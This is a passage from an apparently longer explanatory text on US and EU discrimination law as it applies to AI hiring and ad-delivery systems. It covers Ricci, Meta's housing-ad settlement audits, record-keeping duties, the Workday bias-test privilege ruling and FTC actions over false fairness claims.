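Retraining a model or choosing another one is different, because everyone still faces the same formula and pass mark. In the closest precedent, *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), a county on Long Island gave police applicants a 25-part exam but scored only nine parts, chosen partly because that combination reduced the disadvantage to Black applicants. A federal appeals court held that this did not break the 1991 ban, since the county scored every applicant in the same way.

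European law also restricts automatic preferences. In *Kalanke* (1995), the CJEU rejected a Bremen rule that always promoted a woman over an equally qualified man where women were under-represented. Two years later it accepted a similar rule that let a man's individual circumstances override the preference. Adding points to every woman's score in Madrid would therefore be risky too.

### Ricci v. DeStefano and the timing of a correction

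In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of both Black and Hispanic candidates, an impact ratio of 0.59. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results, so nobody was promoted. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter, most of whom had done well, sued.

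The Supreme Court ruled for them in 2009 by five votes to four. It held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment, unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. An impact ratio of 0.59 was not enough, because the city also needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller disparity.

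The Court was concerned about people who had already studied for an exam and passed it. It added that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design one that offers everyone a fair opportunity. The timing of a correction to the CV screener therefore matters. An employer that cancels interviews it has already offered to this month's applicants, because too few of those selected are women, is close to New Haven's position. Its legal position is much stronger if it changes the model for next month's applicants instead.

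An employer that has won or lost a disparate-treatment suit can still be sued for disparate impact, and vice versa. Michael Briscoe, a Black firefighter, had the best score on New Haven's oral exam for lieutenant but ranked too low for promotion because the written exam counted for 60% of the total. He sued for disparate impact, and in 2011 an appeals court held that *Ricci* did not bar his claim.

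### Whether choosing a fairer model discriminates

The Office of Legal Counsel would treat even a correction that applies to everyone as discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. It cites an appeals court decision that extended *Ricci* to sex. On this view, the employer that switches to the alternative model discriminates against 22 men.

The Justice Department made a similar argument against Colorado's 2024 act. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* quotes its claim that preventing disparities in effect requires companies to use race and sex "when building and using" a model. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* reports the complaint's further argument that hiring is a zero-sum contest, so recalibrating a model in favour of one group must make it less favourable to another.

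The alternative selects fewer men. The opposing argument is that choosing it before deployment harms no identifiable person, because no man has passed an exam and then lost his place. All the applicants compete under one set of rules, and none of them was entitled to the rules that the first training run happened to produce. If a random seed was the only reason the 22 places went to men, the original model was no more neutral than the alternative.

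This argument has a weak point, because an employer that keeps both models can run next month's applicants through each and identify the men whom only the old model would have selected. Those men's lawyers could ask for the list of names. The argument therefore has to rest on entitlement. A man rejected under the new model has lost no more than an applicant who would have done better if the employer had weighted the interview differently.

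Precedent favours this side. *Hayden* allowed a county to choose its scoring method with race in mind, and the passage in *Ricci* about designing tests also supports it. The Office of Legal Counsel bases its claim about neutral actions partly on Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case. But *Hayden* is older than *Ricci* and binds only courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and the current Supreme Court is less sympathetic to race-conscious decisions. An employer faces less risk when it corrects a disparity between men and women than one between races, because the Constitution's restrictions are strictest on race.

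The EEOC has also withdrawn its guidance on voluntary affirmative action. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* explains that the withdrawal does not overrule the two Supreme Court decisions, from 1979 and 1987, that permit some voluntary plans. It also reports that a group of former EEOC leaders called the Justice Department's opinion "legally flawed" and warned that it could mislead employers.

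An employer can reduce the risk of suits from either group by adopting a rule before it sees any results. For example, it could choose the model with the smallest difference between groups, whichever group is behind, from those that meet the accuracy requirement. Hays and colleagues note that a search can minimise the absolute difference. This rule would have helped men if the first model had favoured women, so it is harder to describe as a preference for either. A target such as "45% women" would be much riskier because it looks like a quota.

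### How Meta had to correct its housing advertisements

Meta, which owns Facebook, has had to correct a disparity under a court's supervision and report the results. A company that advertises a flat on Facebook chooses who is eligible to see the ad, and Meta's software decides which of those people see it. In June 2022 the Justice Department alleged that the software relied partly on users' sex and race to predict who would find an ad relevant, so the people who saw housing ads differed from those who were eligible.

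In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to build a "variance reduction system". It also paid $115,054, which the department's case summary describes as the largest penalty then available under the Fair Housing Act.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how the system works:

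1. Meta calculates each group's share of the eligible audience, counting people who see many advertisements more heavily. It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes.
2. Once the advertisement is running, Meta calculates each group's share of the impressions, meaning the times the advertisement has appeared on a screen. The variance is the total variation distance between the two sets of shares, the measure that Mucher and colleagues used for generated pictures. If women are 50% of the eligible audience and receive 60% of the impressions, the variance is 10%.
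3. Advertisements compete in an auction for each space on a user's screen. The system raises or lowers the housing advertisement's bid to bring the shares closer together. The program that decides this receives a summary of the user and the latest group totals, but not the user's own sex or race.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that if the system succeeds, the effect is the same as if Meta had used those characteristics directly. A court would probably agree if it looked at purpose, but might not if it asked whether Meta had treated any individual differently because of race.

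Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets for the share of housing advertisements whose variance had to stay within 10% or 5%. Guidehouse, an outside reviewer, checked the figures every four months. The table covers advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions and draws on Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023 and 2024).

| | Target, early 2023 | Result | Target, mid-2024 | Result |
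|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target, and Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly. But Guidehouse used totals that Meta supplied, so the match is stronger evidence that Meta's arithmetic was correct than that its data was.

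Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by buying 36 pairs of advertisements for things such as golf and a hair product. They labelled one advertisement in each pair as housing to switch the system on. In the 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was always above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. They had to estimate the target shares from the advertisements that ran with the system on, which probably makes it look somewhat more effective than it was, but the system clearly changed who saw the advertisements.

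Meta's system also reduced the number of people advertisements reached by 9.82% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. In four of six tests with the hair product, fewer people in both groups saw the advertisement. Lawyers and computer scientists call this levelling down, and the settlement did not forbid it. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an advertisement's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did.

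The settlement's measure had other gaps. It counted impressions, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. It also gave every advertisement above the minimum size the same weight. Using data on political advertisements, Imana and colleagues calculated that Meta could have met the 81% target for race while leaving out the largest 19% of advertisements, which had 78.9% of the impressions. They did not find that Meta had done so.

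Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, for which it had no agreed targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product advertisement as housing, 43–44% of the users who saw it were Black. When they labelled it as a job or credit advertisement, the share was 55–60%, not far below the 60–65% without the system. They tested only one advertisement on three audiences, but the results suggest that the binding targets led to a larger reduction.

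On 9 June 2026, the department that had required Meta to narrow these differences published its opinion that acting to change a racial balance is discrimination. The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June.

### A disparity found and ignored

Companies that fear being sued for correcting a disparity may do nothing about it, or stop testing for disparities. Labour economists told Bloomberg Government that fewer new clients had been asking for broad audits in recent years. But Massachusetts accused the lender Earnest of failing to test its models, so not knowing about a disparity is a poor defence, and knowing about one and doing nothing can be worse.

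Suppose an audit in March finds that the current model has an impact ratio of 0.72. In April an engineer shows her manager the alternative, which has a ratio of 0.86 and two fewer successes in 500. He replies that nobody has complained, and the employer keeps the current model. In October a group of rejected women sue.

The audit gives claimants evidence of the disparity and the practice that caused it. The engineer's comparison gives them the alternative, which claimants normally struggle to find without access to the model. The test under Title VII is whether the employer "refuses to adopt" the alternative, and the manager's reply is a written refusal. If the employer screens 2,000 people a month, it will also reject at least 132 women during a six-month delay whom the alternative would have selected, and some of them could claim back pay.

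Rejecting a nearly free way to reduce a disparity, without giving a reason, might help to prove intent. Knowing about a disparity is not the same as wanting it, but the Supreme Court held in a 1979 school segregation case that foreseeable effects are relevant evidence of purpose. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), it said that the existence of a suitable alternative with less effect on a racial group can be evidence that an employer's test is a pretext for discrimination. This matters more if courts adopt the Justice Department's view that disparate impact should only expose hidden intent, because an unexplained rejection makes the employer's motives look suspicious.

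The manager could have had a good reason to reject the alternative. If it had passed more people who later made serious errors in clients' tax returns, and he had said so in April, the women would have had to challenge that reason rather than rely on his indifference.

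## What to document and what can be kept confidential

Whether a test report helps or hurts a company depends mostly on what the company does after reading it. When the rejected women sued the employer that had ignored its audit, the March report and the engineer's comparison helped them because both proved that the employer knew about the disparity. If the employer had switched models in April, the same documents would have shown that it had looked for a problem and corrected it.

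Some companies conclude that it is safer not to test, or not to write the results down. This avoids creating evidence that they knew of a problem, but also evidence that they took care, and the missing records can count against them. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns that if an employer has kept no data on adverse impact, a claimant or an agency may infer that adverse impact occurred.

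Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally bars claimants from using a company's later correction of its model to prove earlier fault. But the rule usually doesn't cover the test that led to the correction, and claimants can cite the correction for other purposes, such as proving that a better model was feasible if the company denies it.

### Six documents

Machine learning researchers devised the datasheet and the model card. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, borrowing the idea from the sheets that accompany electronic components. Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed model cards the following year. The other documents come from employment law, data protection law and ordinary record-keeping.

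- A datasheet describes the training data: where it came from, which people it covers or leaves out, who assigned the labels, and which uses it does not suit. For a hiring model the label matters most, because "hired" does not mean "did the job well".
- A model card describes one version of the model. It gives the intended use, the accuracy, the known limitations, and test results for each group separately and for combined groups such as Black women.
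- A validation study links the model's scores to the work. It sets out what the job involves, how the employer measured performance, whom it studied, how strong the link was and which alternatives it considered. A model card can only report a disparity, whereas a validation study may justify it.
- An impact assessment, which the deployer should write before using the system, describes the decision, the people it affects, what could go wrong and who is responsible for preventing it. The employer in Madrid already needs one under data protection law. California's privacy regulator requires something similar from larger businesses that use automated systems for hiring, with a deadline at the end of 2027 for systems already in use.
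- A decision log records the date, model version, score, pass mark and outcome for each applicant, and the reason whenever a recruiter overrides the model.
- A complaint log records what people complained about, which version had assessed them, what the company found and what it changed.

Companies should record facts and leave legal conclusions to their lawyers. An engineer who writes that a model "is illegal" is guessing, since the employer may be able to justify the disparity in its outputs, and a claimant's lawyer could quote the sentence in court. But telling engineers to leave out the figures that show the disparity would be much worse, because nobody could correct the problem and the instruction would look like concealment.

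### How long to keep the records

| Law | Records | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| US federal employment rules | Applications and other hiring records | One year, or until the case ends if someone files a charge |
| California | Employment records, including data from automated systems | Four years |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Vendor's version numbers, changelogs and notices to deployers | Three years after creating the record |
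| Colorado, from January 2027 | Deployer's records showing that it complied | Three years after the decision |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Vendor's technical documentation for a high-risk system | Ten years after the system reaches the market |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The system's automatic logs | Six months |

The California Civil Rights Department (2025) announced the four-year rule when it published the state's regulations on automated decisions. Colorado's periods come from the Colorado General Assembly's 2026 act, which also requires vendors to tell deployers about any update likely to change the system's results. Deployers need these notices for their own records, because otherwise they can't tell which version rejected someone.

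Suppose the employer rejects applicants in Denver, Los Angeles and Madrid on 1 February 2028. It must keep the Denver records until February 2031 and the Los Angeles records until February 2032, but the Madrid logs only until August 2028. The simplest policy in the United States is to keep all records for the longest period. Doing the same in Madrid would be risky, because European data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. The AI Act also requires vendors to delete sensitive data, such as applicants' race, once they have used it to correct a bias. The employer can keep what it needs to defend itself against legal claims, but it should write down why it needs each item and for how long.

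A company must suspend its deletion schedules once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If it then deletes electronic records to keep them from an opponent, a US federal judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company.

### An extract for the CV screener

The employer's file on the CV screener might include these entries:

| Document | Entry |
|---|---|
| Datasheet | 14,200 applications for accountancy jobs, 2018 to 2025. Label: whether the company hired the applicant. Nobody has compared the label with later job performance. |
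| Model card | Version 3.2, for accountancy jobs only. March 2026 test: passed 370 of 1,000 men and 280 of 1,000 women (impact ratio 0.76, z = 4.3). Without a career gap of more than a year, 40% of each sex passed. Not tested for age or disability. |
| Validation study | None for the gap penalty. Study of first-year errors by 310 accountants due in September 2026. |
| Impact assessment | Main risk: rejecting good applicants who left work to raise children. Responsible: head of recruitment. |
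| Decision log | 4 March 2026, applicant 20417. Version 3.2, score 58, pass mark 65. Recruiter overrode the rejection because the applicant had used a 14-month gap to pass her final accounting exams. |
| Complaint log | 11 March 2026, applicant 20533 asked whether her career break had counted against her. Recruiter confirmed that it had. Version 3.3, without the penalty, replaced 3.2 on 2 April and passed 327 of 1,000 men and 323 of 1,000 women in tests. Recruiter rescored her application and offered an interview. |

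A claimant rejected in February could use this file to show the disparity and its cause, and without a validation study the employer has no justification for version 3.2. But the file also shows that the employer found the problem in March and removed it within weeks, which limits the number of people who can claim and makes intent hard to prove.

### Evidence in California and Connecticut, a defence in Texas

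In California and Connecticut, a court weighs anti-bias testing as evidence alongside everything else. The testing is not a true defence, which would defeat the claim once the defendant proved it.

Fox Rothschild (2025) notes that under California's regulations, evidence that an employer tested its system, or did not, is relevant both to a discrimination claim and to any defence available to the employer. The quality, effectiveness, recency and scope of the testing all count, as do its results and the employer's response to them. If the employer tested the CV screener once in 2023, on 200 applications, and has changed the model twice since, that test would help it little.

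An employer does not break the California regulations merely by failing to test for bias, although Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, of the law firm Littler, describe the regulations as requiring such testing. The practical difference is small, because an employer that skips the tests gives every claimant an extra argument.

Connecticut's wording is similar but more permissive. Proskauer quotes the provision that a court or the state's human rights commission "may consider evidence of anti-bias testing or similar proactive efforts". *AI Responsibility and Transparency Act*, a guide from CBIA, the state's main business association, lists the test results and the employer's response among the factors they can consider. ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5* adds that testing is not a formal safe harbour. An employer that tests thoroughly can still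 lose if it cannot justify the disparity that remains.

The Texas act, which bans only intentional discrimination, contains a true defence. A company is not liable if it discovers its violation through testing or feedback from users and others. It is also not liable if it finds the violation in an internal review while substantially following a recognised risk framework, such as the one from NIST, the US standards agency. As worded, the defence does not require the company to correct what it finds.

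This defence mainly helps a company whose tests reveal that an employee deliberately changed a model, because companies rarely discover by testing that they intended to discriminate. It also offers no protection against claims under other laws, such as Title VII.

According to Ogletree Deakins, Colorado's 2026 act replaced the defences in its 2024 act with the 60-day period for correcting violations. The firm still recommends bias audits because liability under ordinary discrimination law has not changed.

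An employer that wants a court in California or Connecticut to count its testing in its favour has to show the court the tests. If it relies on the favourable ones, it will usually have to hand over the others on the same subject. Workday has so far avoided this by not using its tests in its defence.

### How Workday kept its bias tests confidential

The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* first asked for the company's bias tests more than a year before they got a ruling. According to an order of 19 May 2025, they wanted the group membership data Workday had used to check its models for demographic disparities, and Workday replied that no such data existed. They also wanted its internal audits, but Workday said that even the data underlying them was protected as its lawyers' work product, because the lawyers had to curate it. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler asked for further arguments. The plaintiffs'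 lawyers failed to file them and did not renew the request until April 2026.

Beeler ruled on 29 May 2026. *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, by Houston Harbaugh, a firm that defends employers, gives the fullest account of the ruling. The plaintiffs wanted the code, results and data from the tests, and argued that attorney-client privilege protects communications but not facts. They said that data scientists had written the code and regulations had dictated what to test, so involving a lawyer could not turn technical work into legal advice.

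Workday relied on a detailed declaration from one of its in-house lawyers, who said that the company's lawyers had selected the data, that the purpose of the tests was to obtain legal advice, and that only people who needed the material for that advice could see it. Beeler accepted this and held that the data, code and results were all privileged. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) quotes her finding that Workday had shown "more than mere direction from its attorneys". Another of her reasons was that Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator.

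The plaintiffs argued that Workday had lost any privilege because it had advertised its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet", because it had not kept its audit data from 2023 and 2024, and because an outside auditor had received 2023 test data for Spotlight, a tool Workday acquired in 2024 when it bought the software company HiredScore. All three arguments failed. Beeler held that the fact sheet did not waive the privilege because it only mentioned, outside the lawsuit, that the tests existed. Workday had not argued in court that the tests proved its tools unbiased, and the ruling could well have been different if it had.

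In the same order, the judge refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. CDF Labor Law points out that under Workday's contracts the customers own the data, so a plaintiff's next step is to subpoena the employers.

The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's own workforce reports, including its EEO-1 forms and documents prepared for the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, which checks the employment practices of federal contractors. Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff, so Beeler considered the reports relevant to what the company knew about possible disparities. The reports will probably help less with the age claims, because the EEO-1 counts employees by sex, race and type of job but not by age.

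Commentators disagree about what else Workday had to hand over. According to a summary of Silva Blanco, Medeiros and Ross (2026), in *Behind the Privilege Shield*, the company had to produce the historical data behind its bias audits. Maatman and colleagues and Houston Harbaugh report no such order, and both describe the test data itself as privileged. Their accounts are more detailed, so a company should not assume the ruling forced Workday to disclose the data. The privilege did not cover raw applicant records as such, but most of those belonged to Workday's customers.

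On 24 June Judge Lin upheld the decision, calling it "well-reasoned". The decision does not bind other courts, and another judge could rule differently if the declaration were less convincing.

### Whether the ruling fits Upjohn

The leading case on corporate privilege is *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). A drug company's general counsel had sent managers a questionnaire about possible bribes to foreign officials, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. The Supreme Court held that the answers were privileged but the facts in them were not, so the authorities could still question the same managers about the payments.

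Beeler agreed that facts are not privileged but distinguished *Upjohn* because it concerned what employees told a lawyer, not data that lawyers had chosen. She preferred *Suboh v. BellSouth*, a 2004 decision by a federal court in Georgia. Under *Suboh*, the raw data behind a statistical analysis is not privileged, but a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it can be, because they reveal the lawyer's thinking. Favro, in *AI Governance*, calls it "a striking development" that Beeler treated the test data as more than underlying facts.

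The reasoning is convincing for the selection of data, but less so for the results. If a lawyer compares women who have career gaps with men who do not, an opponent can tell from that choice which claim the lawyer fears. But the rate at which a model passes women is a fact about the model, and an engineer who tested the same applications without consulting a lawyer would have measured the same rate.

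By applying attorney-client privilege to the whole set of tests, Beeler gave the data stronger protection than the work-product rule normally would. The work-product rule, which Workday had invoked in 2025, covers material prepared because of expected litigation, and its usual purpose is to protect a lawyer's thinking. An opponent who shows a substantial need for the factual parts of that material can often obtain them, an exception that attorney-client privilege doesn't have.

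The ruling arguably keeps some of the most useful evidence hidden. Beeler acknowledged that the tests had some value as evidence, though she said they were "not the best evidence" of disparate impact. Real applicants' scores and rejections would indeed better show the effect on them, but the plaintiffs have struggled to get those records. The tests could also be the best evidence of what the company knew.

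In *Upjohn*, the Court assumed that an opponent could find the facts elsewhere. Applicants can do that only if they obtain the records and can run the software themselves, which requires cooperation or a court order. They would find it hard to assess even Workday's 2025 statement that it had no data on group membership. The statement may be compatible with the bias tests, for instance if the lawyers estimated applicants' characteristics, but nobody outside the company can check.

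The best argument for the ruling is that companies will ask their lawyers fewer difficult questions if opponents can read the answers. Congress dealt with the same problem differently for lenders. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act, certain tests that lenders run on themselves are privileged, but only if the lender takes appropriate action to correct any likely violation. Beeler's reasoning does not include this condition. The tests must also generate new information, as trials with invented applicants do, so a statistical study of existing loan files does not qualify. A similar rule for hiring software would encourage companies to test but would not protect those that find a disparity and do not correct it.

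### Privileged tests and tests meant for disclosure

Houston Harbaugh advises companies to keep two kinds of testing apart. Suppose the vendor of the CV screener does this.

On the privileged track, the company's lawyer asks whether the company could defend the gap penalty against a claim by rejected mothers. The lawyer chooses the applications and comparisons, instructs a data scientist in writing, and shares the results only with people who need them for the legal advice. On the disclosure track, engineers run the same standard tests on every release and put the results in the model card. They write the card assuming that customers, regulators and claimants will read it.

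Lawyers have to take a real part in the work for the privilege to apply. Favro contrasts Workday's success with a copyright case against OpenAI, in which a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs was not privileged because lawyers had played little or no real part in creating it. Silva Blanco and colleagues warn that a company may also lose the privilege by delegating the tests to outside consultants.

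In the Ninth Circuit, a communication with both legal and business purposes is privileged only if its primary purpose is legal, and bias tests nearly always have both. A vendor that uses the lawyer's tests to decide whether each release is ready will struggle to show that their main purpose was legal advice. Restricting access to the results strengthens the privilege but keeps them from the engineers who could fix the model. The lawyer can get around this by advising the vendor to remove the gap penalty. The changelog then records the removal, and the advice stays privileged.

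A company can also lose the privilege by using the results in marketing. Workday mentioned in its fact sheet that tests took place. A brochure that said tests found no bias would also disclose their conclusion, and a vendor that repeated the claim in court would probably have to produce the data behind it.

Regulatory filings carry the same risk. Houston Harbaugh cites a Ninth Circuit decision holding that documents prepared for submission to the tax authorities were not privileged. The same court has refused to let companies show privileged documents to the government while withholding them from private claimants. An audit for New York City therefore belongs on the disclosure track from the start, with separate data and preferably separate staff.

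A vendor also cannot keep a problem off the model card just because a lawyer's test revealed it. From January 2027, Colorado's act requires vendors to tell deployers about known limitations. The act protects legally privileged information, but the privilege covers the lawyer's report, not the fact that the screener penalises career gaps. A claimant can question the vendor's engineers about that fact under oath. A model card that listed no limitations would be false as well as incomplete.

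Deployers, by contrast, want to see the vendor's test results. A vendor that shares privileged tests with its customers risks losing the privilege, so it may hand over very little even under a contract promising "all test results". An employer deploying the system should ask for specific tests that the vendor runs for disclosure, and reserve the right to run its own.

This arrangement offers less protection in Madrid. Advice from in-house lawyers is not privileged in the European Commission's competition investigations, and national rules vary. The AI Act will also require vendors of high-risk systems to give regulators their technical documentation, including test results, on request.

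### Trade secrets

A company can keep its source code and model weights from the public, but it may have to disclose them in a lawsuit even if it calls them trade secrets. US judges commonly order companies to disclose trade secrets to the other side's lawyers and experts, who may not pass them on.

Colorado's act does not require companies to reveal trade secrets, but a deployer that withholds information from a rejected applicant on this ground must tell the applicant that it is doing so. ArentFox Schiff reports that employers in Connecticut must also name the legal protection they rely on. An applicant who receives either notice knows that there is withheld information to request in a lawsuit.

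The CJEU took a similar approach in February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. She was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the scoring company had used her data. If the scoring company thought the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to the regulator or the court, which would decide how much she could see. A vendor can therefore usually keep its formula confidential, but it should prepare an explanation that does not reveal it.

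### False claims of fairness

A company that cannot disclose its tests should be careful about advertising their results. IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software had "zero gender or racial bias", although government tests had found that its error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later the agency's chair, supported the FTC's case against the company but wrote that software can be unbiased without having equal error rates. IntelliVision's mistake was to leave "bias" undefined, so it had to be able to support its claim under every reasonable meaning customers might give the word.

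The FTC has continued to bring such cases since the change of administration. In April 2025 it accused Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent tests had found 53%. A company's first such case often ends without a fine, but breaking the resulting order can cost it more than $50,000 per violation.

In May 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the FTC to investigate the consulting firm Aon, which it accused of falsely marketing its hiring tests as free of bias. The ACLU argued that questions about traits such as positivity could disadvantage autistic people and people with mental health conditions. The FTC seems to have taken no public action.

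States can also act. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which had advertised a very low error rate for software that summarises patients' records. The company agreed to explain how it calculates any such figure it publishes. So Texas polices false claims about AI, even though its AI act does not treat a disparity alone as discrimination.

Customers may have more to gain than regulators from seeing a vendor's test results. Suppose the vendor's salesperson writes that the CV screener "has no gender bias" a month after the vendor's own test found an impact ratio of 0.76. The employer relies on this statement, buys the software and later pays $1 million towards a settlement. The employer could sue for misrepresentation, and because courts often refuse to apply a contract's liability cap to deliberate fraud, the vendor might owe far more than the $200,000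 cap in its standard contract. The vendor could not easily defend the statement without producing the test.

A safer advertisement would give the version, the date, the numbers and what the vendor did not test: "In April 2026, version 3.3 passed 327 of 1,000 men and 323 of 1,000 women applying for accountancy jobs. We have not tested it for age or disability."
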